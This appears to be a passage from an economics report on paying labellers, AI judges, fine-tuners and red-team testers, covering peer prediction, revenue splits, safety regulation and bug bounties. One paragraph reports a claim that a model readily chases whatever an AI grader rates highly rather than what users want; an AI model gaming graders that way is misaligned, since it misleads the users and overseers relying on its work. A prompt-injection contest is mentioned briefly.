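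Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, solved this part of the problem by treating each report as a forecast of what the other person will say. They had uses such as academic reviewing and online recommendations in mind. In the X-ray example, a labeller who reports pneumonia is in effect forecasting a 50% chance that her colleague will also report it. If she reports "normal", the forecast is 11%. The marketplace then pays her with a proper scoring rule, a formula that on average pays forecasters most for stating what they really believe. One such rule pays

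1 − (q − x)²,

where q is the forecast and x is 1 if the colleague reports pneumonia and 0 otherwise. A labeller who has seen pneumonia earns 0.75 by saying so and 0.60 on average by hiding it. One who has seen a normal scan earns 0.90 on average by saying so and 0.75 by lying. Honest reporting is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing their behaviour while everyone else stays honest.

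But this rule has other equilibria. If all the labellers always say "normal", each earns 0.99 a scan, while honest labellers average 0.87. Dasgupta and Ghosh describe this as a known weakness of earlier peer-prediction rules. The marketplace must also know how common pneumonia is and how accurate the labellers are to work out the forecasts.

### Agreement beyond chance

Dasgupta and Ghosh's own rule removes the reward for blind agreement by using the fact that each person labels many images. The reward for one scan is

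R = A − B,

where A is 1 if the labeller and a randomly chosen colleague agree on that scan and 0 if they don't. B is an estimate of how often the two would agree on unrelated scans. In the simplest version, the marketplace takes one other scan that the labeller has read and a different one that the colleague has read, and sets B to 1 if their answers happen to match.

Careful labellers say "normal" on 82% of scans, so their answers on two unrelated scans match with probability 0.82² + 0.18² = 0.7048.

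| What both labellers do | Agreement on the same scan | Agreement on different scans | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read each scan carefully | 0.82 | 0.7048 | 0.1152 |
| Always say "normal" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Say "normal" at random 90% of the time | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0 |

If labellers were paid simply for agreeing, the random guessers would earn the same as the careful readers. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that honest work is an equilibrium under their rule, and that no other equilibrium pays labellers more. The proof assumes that the questions are yes-or-no and that labellers don't know whom the marketplace has paired them with.

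If the labeller is right with probability p, her colleague with probability q, and a share h of the scans is normal, her average reward is

2(2p − 1)(2q − 1)·h(1 − h).

A specialist who is right 99% of the time earns 0.141 a scan even if all her colleagues are right only 90% of the time, so the formula still rewards skill. That holds as long as the colleagues' mistakes are independent. If they have all learned to mistake the same harmless shadow for pneumonia, the specialist loses money by labelling it correctly. Rewards also shrink when a condition is rare. If 99% of scans were normal, careful labellers would earn about a ninth as much.

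Suppose a labeller values the time and effort of reading a scan carefully at $1. The marketplace must then pay at least $8.68 a point to make careful reading worthwhile. Rewards on single scans can be negative, and Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding one point to every payment to prevent this. At that rate, the extra point adds $8.68 a scan, even for labellers who always say "normal". It is cheaper to pay each labeller for their total points over all 500 scans. A careful labeller then earns $500 on average and is very unlikely to end up below zero.

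Hidden tests can create the same incentive. If the marketplace pays $125 for each correct test answer beyond the fifth, a careful labeller again averages $500 and the lazy one gets nothing. Dasgupta and Ghosh call random checks "very wasteful" at the scale needed to motivate people, but they leave out the formal argument, and whether the checks are wasteful depends on prices. In this example the tests cost $10,000, while a second reading of all 50,000 scans costs $50,000 more in wages. Hidden tests seem the better value when experts agree on the answers, while peer prediction is more useful when experts disagree or the buyer wants a second opinion on every item anyway.

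Later work has relaxed many of the original conditions. Correlated agreement handles questions with more than two answers by estimating from the data which pairs of answers occur together more often than by chance. Other versions allow for labellers of different ability, and *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) shows that a fixed number of tasks is enough. In the Bayesian truth serum, an older alternative, people give their own answer and predict everyone else's, but the method needs a large crowd for each question. Outside labelling, the decentralised marketplace Bittensor scores its validators by their agreement with one another.

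### When everyone asks the same AI

All these rules rely on people agreeing because they have looked at the same thing. Labellers who consult the same AI model will agree even if none of them has looked. Suppose two labellers paste every scan into a model that is as accurate as they are, and it gives both the same answers. They agree on every shared scan, and their answers on unrelated scans match 70.48% of the time. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule pays each of them 0.295 a scan, more than two and a half times what they would earn by labelling the scans themselves.

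This kind of cheating was common even when the models were much weaker. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 estimate that as many as 40% of workers on the labelling platform Mechanical Turk used language models to cheat when summarising text. Cheating is harder to detect when the label is a ticked box, such as one for "pneumonia", because a tick has none of the stylistic clues that text can contain.

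The proposed remedy is to pay only for agreement beyond what an AI model's labels can account for. The buyer first labels the scans with a model and groups them by those labels. It then applies the agreement rule within each group, so the shared scan and the unrelated one have the same AI label. Labellers who copy the model call every scan in the "normal" group "normal", so they agree as often on unrelated scans as on shared ones and earn nothing. Two careful people whose mistakes are independent of the model's still earn about 0.07 a scan. They earn less than before because the buyer no longer pays them for information it already has from the model. If the model were always right, they too would earn nothing.

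Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on real labels from two sources. In one, workers had judged whether social media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic, and in the other they had chosen between pairs of AI answers. The researchers replaced some of the workers with simulated cheaters, who copied GPT-4, guessed at random or mostly gave the most common answer. The table shows the probability that each rule scored a real worker above a cheater, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

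| Rule | Toxic comments | Choosing between AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agreement | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Correlated agreement | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Agreement beyond the buyer's AI labels | 0.91 | 0.85 |

The new rule helped most with the choices between AI answers, where it was also steadier than correlated agreement. In the worst tenth of those trials, correlated agreement scored 0.43 or less, which is worse than chance, while the new rule scored 0.77 or less. But some real workers scored below the average cheater, perhaps because they had drawn hard questions or were cheating themselves, so a low score is weak grounds for refusing to pay someone. The scores also didn't affect anyone's pay, so the test shows that the rule can detect simulated cheating, but not that it would make people work harder.

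The method works best when the buyer correctly guesses which model the cheaters are using. If the guess is wrong, much of the suspicious agreement can remain, and some remained even when the buyer and the cheaters used the same model. The method also offers less protection against a labeller who does the work and then blends in the AI's answer, for instance by reporting pneumonia if either she or the model detects it. Zhang and colleagues show that such blends can pay more than honesty, though they consider them unrealistic for people who are cheating to save effort. The five models they tested are also far behind those of 2026, and the rule has less to reward as models get closer to matching human judgement.

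### AI models as judges

A buyer could have an AI model grade the work instead of using a second worker. This is appealing for red-team reports, research proposals and similar work, where there are no simple labels to compare and expert readers are expensive. Whether it makes sense depends on how well the model's judgement matches the experts'.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured this for AI safety research proposals. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals and asked ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field to score them from 1 to 5. Each proposal was scored independently by four researchers, who then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

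Before the discussions, researchers' preferences between two proposals matched those of the other pair only 53% of the time. Afterwards, overall agreement was no better, at 49%, but it was 68% when a researcher was strongly confident. The final benchmark keeps 92 comparisons in which a strongly confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers would agree with an estimated 77% of those choices. The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with 60%, and most other models did about as well as chance.

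The more accurate a judge is, the stronger the incentive it can provide. Suppose a buyer offers a $100 bonus for the better of two red-team reports. With a human judge who is right 77% of the time, writing the better report raises a tester's chance of the bonus from 23% to 77%, which is worth $54 to her. With an AI judge that is right 60% of the time, it is worth only $20. If writing the better report takes extra care that costs her $30, she will take that care for the human judge but not for the AI.

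Some of the models' errors looked fixable. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points, so Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question improved their accuracy by 17 points, but this was measured on only 18 pairs.

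These results are a rough guide at best. With 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way. One reader of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the AI models hadn't had enough resources to form a considered opinion either.

Even an accurate AI judge may become less accurate once pay depends on its scores, because workers will learn what it rates highly. They can also get help from other models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not that is what the user wanted. A tester who had such a model write her report might collect the bonus without finding anything important.

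Human panels are harder to fool in this way, and *TASTE* suggests a way to run them. Labellers could discuss difficult cases in pairs, while the marketplace pays them only for agreeing with people in other pairs. Partners could then correct each other's careless mistakes, but they couldn't earn money just by agreeing with each other. Paying extra for confident answers would be riskier, since everyone would soon claim to be confident.

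### The labelling industry in 2026

Expert judgement has become a large business, with companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor supplying AI developers with people to label data and to write and grade examples. Recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), though an advertised rate doesn't show how many hours of work a person will get. If peer prediction used attorneys at this rate, which is the top of the market, a second opinion that took 15 minutes would add $100 to the price of a single item.

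Mercor, founded in 2023, recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other professionals, and its growth gives some idea of the demand for them. Its annualised revenue rose from $100 million to $500 million in the six months to September 2025. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reported that by July 2026 the company was in talks with investors at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation nine months earlier.

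A few large developers account for much of the demand. Mercor's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta, which part-owns Mercor's rival Scale AI, was also a customer until it paused its projects in spring 2026. Suppliers compete hard for these accounts. Scale AI sued Mercor in September 2025, alleging that a former Scale executive had taken more than 100 confidential documents to Mercor, including strategies about a large customer, according to Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025). Because there are so few buyers, contractors have little power to negotiate, and a single cancelled project can leave many of them without work.

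Contractors have sued Mercor over how it treats them, and one class action alleges that the company monitored their computers and shared the data with clients, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors data handling*. Mercor strongly disputes the lawsuits' claims. Paying by the hour for work that the buyer cannot check naturally leads to this kind of monitoring, and better ways of measuring quality would make it less necessary.

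Most of the legal trouble followed a data breach that began several steps up the supply chain. Hackers obtained the login details of a maintainer of LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. On 27 March 2026 they published two versions of the library containing code that stole passwords and keys. The versions were online for only about 40 minutes, but they affected thousands of companies, including Mercor. The hackers took about four terabytes of Mercor's data, according to court filings and the hackers' own claims, reported in The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The data included video interviews and identity documents, and may have included the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people. The OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information*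 (2026) reports at least seven class actions by late April.

Mercor's customers worried instead that the breach had revealed how they select data and instruct labellers, which can be harder for a rival to copy than the dataset itself. Because Mercor worked for several competing developers at once, one breach may have exposed the methods of all of them. Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running.

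A small buyer has fewer secrets to lose, but it still needs to keep its test items hidden. If the software firm's 1,000 test scans leaked with their answers, labellers could look up the answers, and the firm would have to pay a radiologist another $10,000 for new test scans. The firm can reduce that risk by keeping the answers on its own computers and scoring the tests itself, so that the labelling company never learns which scans are tests.

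## Sharing revenue between model makers, fine-tuners and testers

Labellers are usually paid whether or not the finished product sells, but the company that built the general model often has a continuing stake in sales. When the software firm fine-tunes an upstream developer's image model on its X-rays, the new model may stay on the developer's computers, and the firm then pays the developer each time a clinic uses it. The developer earns more if the fine-tuning is good, and the firm earns more if the general model is good. How they divide the revenue affects how much each invests in its part of the work.

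### Fees for training and fees for use

Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, describe a common arrangement in which a firm cleans its data and uploads them to a model developer. The developer charges a fine-tuning fee, which depends on the volume of data and helps to pay for the computing, and then a fee for use. In 2024, OpenAI charged $6 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) to fine-tune its Davinci model and $12 per million to use the result. A firm that trained on 50 million tokens and later processed 2 billion would have paid $300 for training and $24,000 for use.

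The firm itself pays for the data cleaning, which can be expensive. Thomson Reuters reportedly used 4,000 hours of lawyers' and engineers' time to prepare 30,000 legal questions for its AI assistant. The developer benefits too, because a better assistant attracts more queries.

A two-part tariff combines an upfront fee with a charge for use. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* cites a result by Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin that such tariffs can give a monopolist the highest possible return from selling tokens, fine-tuning and usage. They are also easy to enforce. *How to sell a service with uncertain outcomes* (2025) notes that companies like OpenAI keep the fine-tuned model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) hidden, so customers must return to the company for every use.

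A per-use fee works much like a share of revenue as long as prices stay the same. If clinics pay a firm $2 a scan and the developer charges the firm $0.50 of that, the developer receives a quarter of the revenue. But if competition forces the firm to halve its price, the fee takes half of the revenue, while a 25% share would fall to $0.25 a scan.

A fine-tuning firm has the most bargaining power before it starts fine-tuning a model. Hopkins and colleagues note that an application built around one model's peculiarities can be costly to move to another, so a firm that has already fine-tuned may have to accept worse terms.

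### Agreeing on a split before investing

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, model a deal in which the two companies settle the split first. The developer then builds a general model of quality q₀, and the firm fine-tunes it to quality q₁. In the simplest version, revenue equals the final quality. If the developer's share is δ, the two earn

developer: δ·q₁ − c₀·q₀²

firm: (1 − δ)·q₁ − c₁·(q₁ − q₀)²,

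where c₀ and c₁ set how expensive quality is for each of them. Costs rise with the square of the quality added, so each further improvement costs more than the last.

Let c₀ and c₁ both be 1, and measure money in units of $100,000. The firm improves the model until a little more quality would cost as much as the firm's share of the extra revenue, so it adds (1 − δ)/2. By the same reasoning, the developer adds δ/2. With an equal split, each adds 0.25 at a cost of 0.0625. Revenue is then 0.5, and the joint surplus is 0.375, or $37,500.

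A single company that owned both businesses would do better. It would keep all the extra revenue from every improvement, so it would add 0.5 to quality at each stage, for a revenue of 1, costs of 0.5 and a surplus of 0.5. No split of the revenue can achieve this, because the two shares always add up to one and, with these costs, that makes the final quality 0.5 whatever the split. An equal split produces that quality at the lowest total cost.

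Even a developer that can dictate the terms may choose to share revenue. Suppose the firm can improve the model at half the developer's cost, so that c₁ is 0.5. The developer would earn 0.25 by keeping all the revenue, but 0.33 by keeping two thirds, because the firm then has a reason to fine-tune. A split that maximised the joint surplus would give the developer only a third of the revenue, and one that left both with equal profits would give it 42%. Laufer and colleagues propose these splits as what the two sides should agree on, and do not predict which one they will choose.

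Specialists that use a general model may not all improve it. In the economic model, a specialist contributes if its share of the extra revenue from a small improvement exceeds the cost. Otherwise, it free-rides by reselling the general model unchanged, if that is profitable. Specialists that cannot make a profit either way stay out. A company that sells the general image model to clinics without testing it on chest X-rays would be a free-rider, and this might be a sound business decision.

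### Adding a tester

Suppose a tester can also raise the model's quality by finding failures that the firm then repairs, and that her costs follow the same formula. If the three split the revenue equally, each adds only a sixth of a unit of quality.

| Partners with equal shares | Quality each adds | Total quality | Joint surplus | Best possible surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and firm | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
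| Developer, firm and tester | 0.167 | 0.5 | 0.417 | 0.75 |
| Five partners | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.25 |

Adding the tester does not change total quality, because her improvements only replace work that the others no longer find worth doing. The surplus rises slightly, since three people can share the work at a lower total cost than two, but the gap between it and the surplus they could achieve grows much wider. The developer and the firm also have good reason to turn her away, because each earned 0.1875 without her and would earn 0.139 with her. At these costs, any share they offered her would leave them both worse off if they split the rest equally.

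The economist Bengt Holmstrom called this problem moral hazard in teams. In 1982 he proved that when partners divide all the revenue among themselves and can observe only the joint result, there is generally no way to divide it that gets all of them to make the best effort. Each partner would have to receive all the extra revenue their work brought in, and three partners cannot each receive all of the same dollar. Leave-one-out payments for data have the same problem when they add up to more than the model is worth.

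The example also favors revenue shares by assuming that customers pay more for every improvement. If clinics cannot tell that the tester has removed a dangerous failure, revenue stays the same and her share of the increase is zero. She may even lose money by reporting a flaw that delays the launch. Evaluators paid in other ways also face this conflict of interest.

### What fixed fees and bonuses can repair

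A fixed price solves the problem between the developer and the firm if they can measure quality when the developer delivers the general model. Suppose the firm agrees to pay 0.5 ($50,000) for a general model of quality 0.5 and keeps all the revenue from the finished product. The developer spends 0.25 building the model and makes a profit of 0.25. The firm now gets the full benefit of its own improvements, so it adds another 0.5 of quality and also makes a profit of 0.25. Their combined surplus of 0.5 is the highest possible.

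The developer and the firm could also hire the tester for a fixed fee. If they go back to splitting revenue equally and pay her 0.3 to add 0.5 units of quality, total quality rises to 1. Each of them earns 0.2875 after paying half her fee, compared with 0.1875 without her, and she makes 0.05 after her costs. But the fee must depend on her work, and the firm can check only part of what a tester does. A bonus for measured improvement could strengthen her incentive, provided the validation set includes the kinds of cases on which the model fails.

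Holmstrom's remedy was an outsider who takes the money if the team falls short. In the three-partner example, the contract could pay each partner 0.5 if total quality reaches 1.5, and give all the revenue to the outsider if it doesn't. A partner who does their part nets 0.25 and one who slacks gets nothing, so all three have a reason to work as long as they expect the others to. If they expect the others to slack, none will work. The outsider also profits from failure and might bribe a partner to cause it. And if the team narrowly misses the target through bad luck, all the partners will want to cancel the contract.

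### When competition improves the product

When rival firms build on the same general model, the terms of the deal also depend on how those firms compete. The three theoretical models in the rest of this section examine the effects of competition and regulation. Their results come from solving or simulating games, without data on real contracts or safety budgets.

Qian and colleagues consider one developer and two competing firms, such as Harvey and Thomson Reuters, which have both built legal assistants on OpenAI's models. The developer sets its fees for fine-tuning and for use. The firms then decide how much data to clean and train on, and then set their prices. Customers respond to price and quality, and the strength of competition on each can vary separately.

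Tougher price competition can make products worse. Suppose cleaning more X-rays would cost the software firm $15,000 and attract enough clinics to bring in another 10,000 scans. The work is worth doing if the firm makes a profit of $2 a scan, but not if a price war cuts that to $1. The developer may respond by lowering its fine-tuning fee, which encourages the firm to resume some of the cleaning. Qian and colleagues find that customers gain from tougher price competition only when computing or data cleaning is expensive. When both are cheap, customers lose more from the decline in quality than they gain from lower prices.

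In the economic model, competition on quality always benefits customers. It also raises the developer's profits and lowers those of the downstream firms. Publishing comparable test results for diagnostic models could encourage this competition, though firms selling those models might well object.

Governments can also subsidise computing. Beijing has set aside 100 million yuan a year for companies providing large AI models, to cover up to 30% of their computing costs. In the model, such subsidies always help customers, but the benefit exceeds the public cost only when computing and data cleaning are cheap and the subsidy is not too generous. Advice later in the paper reverses the conditions for subsidies and price competition, contradicting its formal results. If those results are right, the case for subsidies strengthens as computing gets cheaper.

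### When firms rely on others for safety

Quality in that model is whatever customers value, which may not include safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, deals with accidents such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice. The downstream firms bear the costs, through damaged reputations or fines. The developer does some safety training, then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms can add safety training of their own before they compete for customers. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

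a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β,

where n is the number of safety examples the developer collects and k the number the firm adds. The costs that training can remove depend on b, and β determines how quickly they fall. The exponent ρ, which is between 0 and 1, reflects the fact that the developer's examples are less relevant to the firm's product. If ρ is 0.5, then 250,000 of the developer's examples do as much good as 500 of the firm's own.

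Each firm adds to the developer's work until it reaches its own target. If the target is 1,000 examples and the firm gets the equivalent of 500 from the developer, it collects another 500. If the developer collects a million, the firm collects none. This reliance does not make the product less safe, because the firm cuts its own work only by the amount the developer's work replaces.

Competition affects the target in two ways. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, so firms spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. With five firms, products halfway between unrelated and identical, and β equal to 1, Tsoy's formulas put the target about 53% above that level. But competition also reduces each firm's profits, which leaves it with less to gain from safety. With five firms, making the products more alike lowers the target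 until they are close substitutes, at about 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, and raises it after that.

Adding rivals always lowers each firm's target. It also gives the developer more customers who will pay for a safer model, so the developer invests more. With enough customers, the developer may do all the safety work. In this model, a firm spends more as competition intensifies if its product is already nearly interchangeable with its rivals'. A firm relies on the developer when many firms share the same general model and the developer's safety work suits their products.

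That reliance can be a problem for the industry, because the developer receives only part of the benefit of its safety work. Suppose it receives half of each firm's gain through a subscription fee, ρ is 0.5, and the firms still do some safety training themselves. The developer then collects only a quarter as many examples as would be best for the industry as a whole. Charging by the token makes this worse because it discourages firms from using the model. In the five-firm example, the developer would collect 27% fewer examples than under a subscription. The firms would gain by jointly paying for more examples, but they negotiate one at a time.

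According to Tsoy, making the developer liable for some of the firms' existing accident costs would not help either, because the developer would raise its fees to cover them. A subsidy for the developer's safety work could help, and could be partly funded by a tax on the companies that benefit. Tsoy's economic model covers only everyday errors that more training data can reduce, not catastrophic risks. It also assumes that no firm can use its access to the AI model to drive the others out of business.

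### Safety rules that backfire

A government might instead set a minimum level of safety for the finished product. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show how this can make the product less safe in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. They reuse the fine-tuning game, with safety in place of quality. Without regulation, if the developer and the firm have equal costs and split revenue equally, each adds 0.25 to the product's safety, for a total of 0.5.

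Now suppose the law requires the firm to sell a product with a safety level of at least 0.49, which the product already exceeds. The developer can then stop investing in safety, because it knows the firm must make up any shortfall. The firm does all the safety work, stops at 0.49 and earns only 0.0049, while the developer's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245. At an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety in this way, so a requirement of 0.4 would reduce it by a fifth. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule will reduce safety whenever both companies receive part of the revenue.

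Rules for both companies can work much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, each company adds 0.5 and earns 0.25, up from 0.1875. This is the best outcome for them both. They could not reach it by sharing revenue alone, because each would have been tempted to cut back after signing. The law makes their promises binding, which may be one reason some AI companies ask for regulation. Laufer and colleagues also simulated almost 50,000 games in which companies invest in both safety and performance, and found the same two effects.

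Minimum standards never backfire in Tsoy's model, although very strict ones can drive the developer out of the market. The two models differ in how a firm responds when the developer does less safety work. Tsoy's firms make up the difference to reach their own target with or without a law, so a weak standard changes nothing. In the fine-tuning game, an unregulated firm adds the same amount of safety whatever it receives, so a developer that cuts back ends up with a less safe product and less revenue. A weak standard forces the firm to make up the difference, so the developer can cut back without losing that revenue. Regulators could test which model is more realistic by checking whether firms spend more on safety testing when their upstream developer spends less.

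## Bounties and prize contests for red teaming

A tester who tries to sell a flaw she has found faces Arrow's paradox, because explaining the flaw to a buyer gives it away. Bounties and prize contests avoid this problem by setting the price before anyone starts looking. The buyer offers a reward for each valid flaw, or a pot of money for the best performers, and outsiders decide whether it is worth their time. They bear the risk of finding nothing, and the buyer has to sort through the submissions.

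### From posted rules to payment

Google's bounty programmes for security bugs in its software show how bounties usually work. As Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) explain in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, each programme publishes a table of maximum rewards, which depend on what the bug would let an attacker do and how sensitive the affected product is. Anyone may send in a report. Google's engineers triage each report by trying to reproduce the bug, checking whether they already know about it, and passing real bugs to the team responsible for the product. A panel sets the payment, usually within two or three weeks, and may adjust it for the quality of the report or for how easily an attacker could use the bug. In 2023, Google paid 632 people in 68 countries.

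Some of Arrow's problem remains because the buyer is also the judge. Google already knows about the bug by the time the tester learns what her report will earn. She has to trust the panel not to underrate it or falsely claim that an employee found it first. Google has a reason to be fair because it needs good reports next year as well. A small firm that runs a single bounty before a launch has less reason to be fair.

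A prize contest has a closing date and a fixed prize fund. Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2024) offered $10,000 for getting past the defences of AI systems, split into prizes of $4,000, $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000 for the top four teams. Teams earned points by solving levels, each of which combined a scenario, a model and a defence. They got bonus points for being among the first to solve a level and for solving levels that most other teams failed to solve, according to Microsoft's *Announcing the Winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025).

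Unlike a bounty, a prize contest fixes the buyer's spending in advance. If the software firm offers a $1,000 bounty for each failure of its diagnostic model and testers find 40, it owes $40,000. A contest with a $10,000 prize costs $10,000 however many failures they find, but the firm has to pay even if the best entry is poor, and the search stops on the closing date.

### How many people will search

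Suppose the firm offers a prize v for one particular flaw. If n people search, each finds the flaw with probability q, and one finder chosen at random gets the prize, then each of them can expect

v · (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ) / n.

The term in the outer brackets is the probability that at least one person finds the flaw. Everyone has the same chance of winning, so each expects an equal share of the average payout. The formula follows from the model in *Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023). The table applies it to a prize of $1,000 and a q of 0.2.

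| People searching | Chance that somebody finds the flaw | What each can expect | Average number of duplicate reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | $200 | 0 |
| 5 | 67% | $134 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 89% | $89 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 99% | $49 | 3.0 |

Real programmes usually pay the first person to report a flaw instead of drawing lots. If everyone is equally fast, each person's expected payment is the same either way. Others who find the same flaw do the same work without being paid. Duplicates also take up the firm's time, because it must investigate a report before it can tell that the flaw is already known.

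If searching takes $100 worth of time, eight people will do it, because each can expect to receive $104 on average and a ninth would lower that to $96. With eight people searching, the firm has an 83% chance of learning about the flaw.

Opening the search to the whole world can lower that chance. In a very large crowd nobody knows how many others are searching, and people join until the total cost of their searches equals the average payout. If c is the cost of a search, the average number of searchers, k, is the solution of

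c·k = v · (1 − e^(−qk)).

With the same numbers, k is again about eight, but sometimes four people search and sometimes twelve. Each extra searcher adds less than the one before, so having four fewer searchers lowers the chance of finding the flaw more than having four extra raises it, and the overall chance falls to 80%. Gersbach and colleagues prove that inviting more people can reduce the probability of success, and that even an unlimited crowd may miss the flaw unless some people are willing to search for free. They also find that a single prize gives the best chance of success, though the buyer may prefer to offer less and accept a lower chance.

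These results favour private programmes, in which the buyer invites a limited number of testers. Each tester faces fewer rivals, and the buyer has fewer reports to read. The buyer can also choose testers with different skills. This matters because the formula assumes that testers find flaws independently, while ten testers running the same software will mostly find the same flaws. The drawback is that a private programme excludes outsiders who may have ideas that nobody else has had.

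Who joins an open programme also depends on what people's time is worth. In the model only those with the lowest costs take part, and Gersbach and colleagues read a low cost as a sign of ability, since experts need less time. But a low cost may only mean that someone earns little per hour. A radiologist who earns $200 an hour has little reason to work an hour for an expected $89, though she might notice a dangerous failure the others would overlook. The software firm would probably do better to invite a few radiologists and pay them for their time.

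### Planted flaws

A tester considering a bounty usually can't be sure there is anything to find. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that the flaw exists, the amounts she could expect in the table are halved. Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske (2024), in *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch*, propose that the buyer plant a flaw and offer a reward for it too. The planted flaw certainly exists and the buyer can make it easy to find, so a dollar offered for it attracts more people than a dollar offered for a real one.

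Suppose the firm invites two testers, and searching could cost each of them anywhere from nothing to $10,000. There is a 50% chance that the model has a serious flaw, and each tester who searches has a 50% chance of finding it if it exists. Knowing about the flaw would be worth $20,000 to the firm, which can offer up to $5,000 in prizes. If it offers all $5,000 for the real flaw, a tester will search only if it costs her less than about $1,200, and the firm gains $880 on average after paying any prizes. If it instead offers $3,400 for the real flaw and $1,600 for an obvious flaw it has planted, testers will search at a cost of up to $2,200, and the firm's average gain rises to $1,110. The chance that they find the real flaw, if there is one, rises from 12% to 21%.

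With a prize budget above about $9,400, the firm could attract as much searching as it wanted without planting any flaws. Planted flaws are therefore most useful to buyers with a lot at stake and little to spend. According to Gersbach and colleagues, one planted flaw is enough, because any money set aside for planted flaws is best spent on the one that is easiest to find.

The buyer must be able to prove what it planted. Otherwise it could call a real flaw a planted one and pay $1,600 instead of $3,400, or advertise a planted flaw that doesn't exist. It could ask a notary to confirm the facts, or it could publish a cryptographic commitment at the start, which nobody can read until the buyer reveals the contents and which the buyer cannot change in the meantime.

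The case for planted flaws is so far theoretical, and the model leaves out a difficulty. Its testers decide only whether to search, and anyone who searches has a chance of finding both flaws. Real testers also choose where to look, so they may hunt for the easy flaw, collect $1,600 and stop, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom's workers concentrate on whichever task pays best. The firm would need to plant a flaw that testers can find only by doing work that also uncovers real ones. For instance, it might train a test copy of the diagnostic model to miss pneumonia on scans from one type of machine. It would then have to make sure that clinics never received that copy.

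Planted flaws could also help with triage, because a buyer could start with the reports from people who had also found the planted flaw. Less than a quarter of the reports sent to the major bounty platforms were valid, according to a 2017 study that Gersbach and colleagues cite. If checking a report takes $50 worth of an engineer's time, finding a valid one costs more than $200 on average. The problem worsened in 2025, when people began to use AI to write reports and many programmes received a flood of worthless ones. The number of people who found the planted flaw would also help the buyer interpret a lack of other reports, since if nobody reports even an easy flaw, probably nobody has looked.

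As a programme gets older, it becomes more likely to receive no reports, because bounty hunters move on to newer ones. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues found in 2017 that the probability of finding a bug falls in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch, so by day 30 it is about a quarter of what it was on day 1. Planting a new flaw might bring some hunters back.

### What happened when Google raised its rewards

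Google's main bounty programme had barely changed its rewards since 2013. In July 2024 it raised the top reward from $31,337 to $101,010 but did not change rewards for Google's least important products. Wang and colleagues, who work at Google Research, compared the confirmed bugs, excluding duplicates, reported in the 18 months before the change with those reported in the six months after it. They measured the response as an elasticity, the percentage change in the number of bugs divided by the percentage change in the average payment. An elasticity of 1 means that doubling the payment doubles the number of bugs.

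| Bugs | Per month before | Per month after | Change in number | Change in average payment | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | +37% | +177% | 0.21 |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | +55% | +230% | 0.24 |
| "High merit" (exceptionally good reports) | 1.5 | 4.7 | +211% | +157% | 1.34 |

The response was strongest in Tier 0, the products where a bug could do the most damage, with an elasticity of 7.24. Testers had been finding about one Tier 0 bug every three months, and afterwards they found about three a month. The elasticity estimate is very rough because there were so few bugs, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 2 to 32.

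The higher rewards had much less effect on the total number of bugs. Google's payments rose from about $53,000 a month to about $202,000, so each additional bug cost it roughly $11,500. It's also uncertain whether the higher rewards caused the overall increase. The number of bugs rose by 11% in two other Google programmes whose rewards stayed the same. When Wang and colleagues tested for a sudden jump in July 2024, the increase in all bugs was within the range of ordinary monthly variation, while the increase in Tier 0 bugs was not. Excluding bugs in Google's cloud products, which got their own bounty programme that October, the number of Tier 0 and high-merit bugs still rose, but the total did not.

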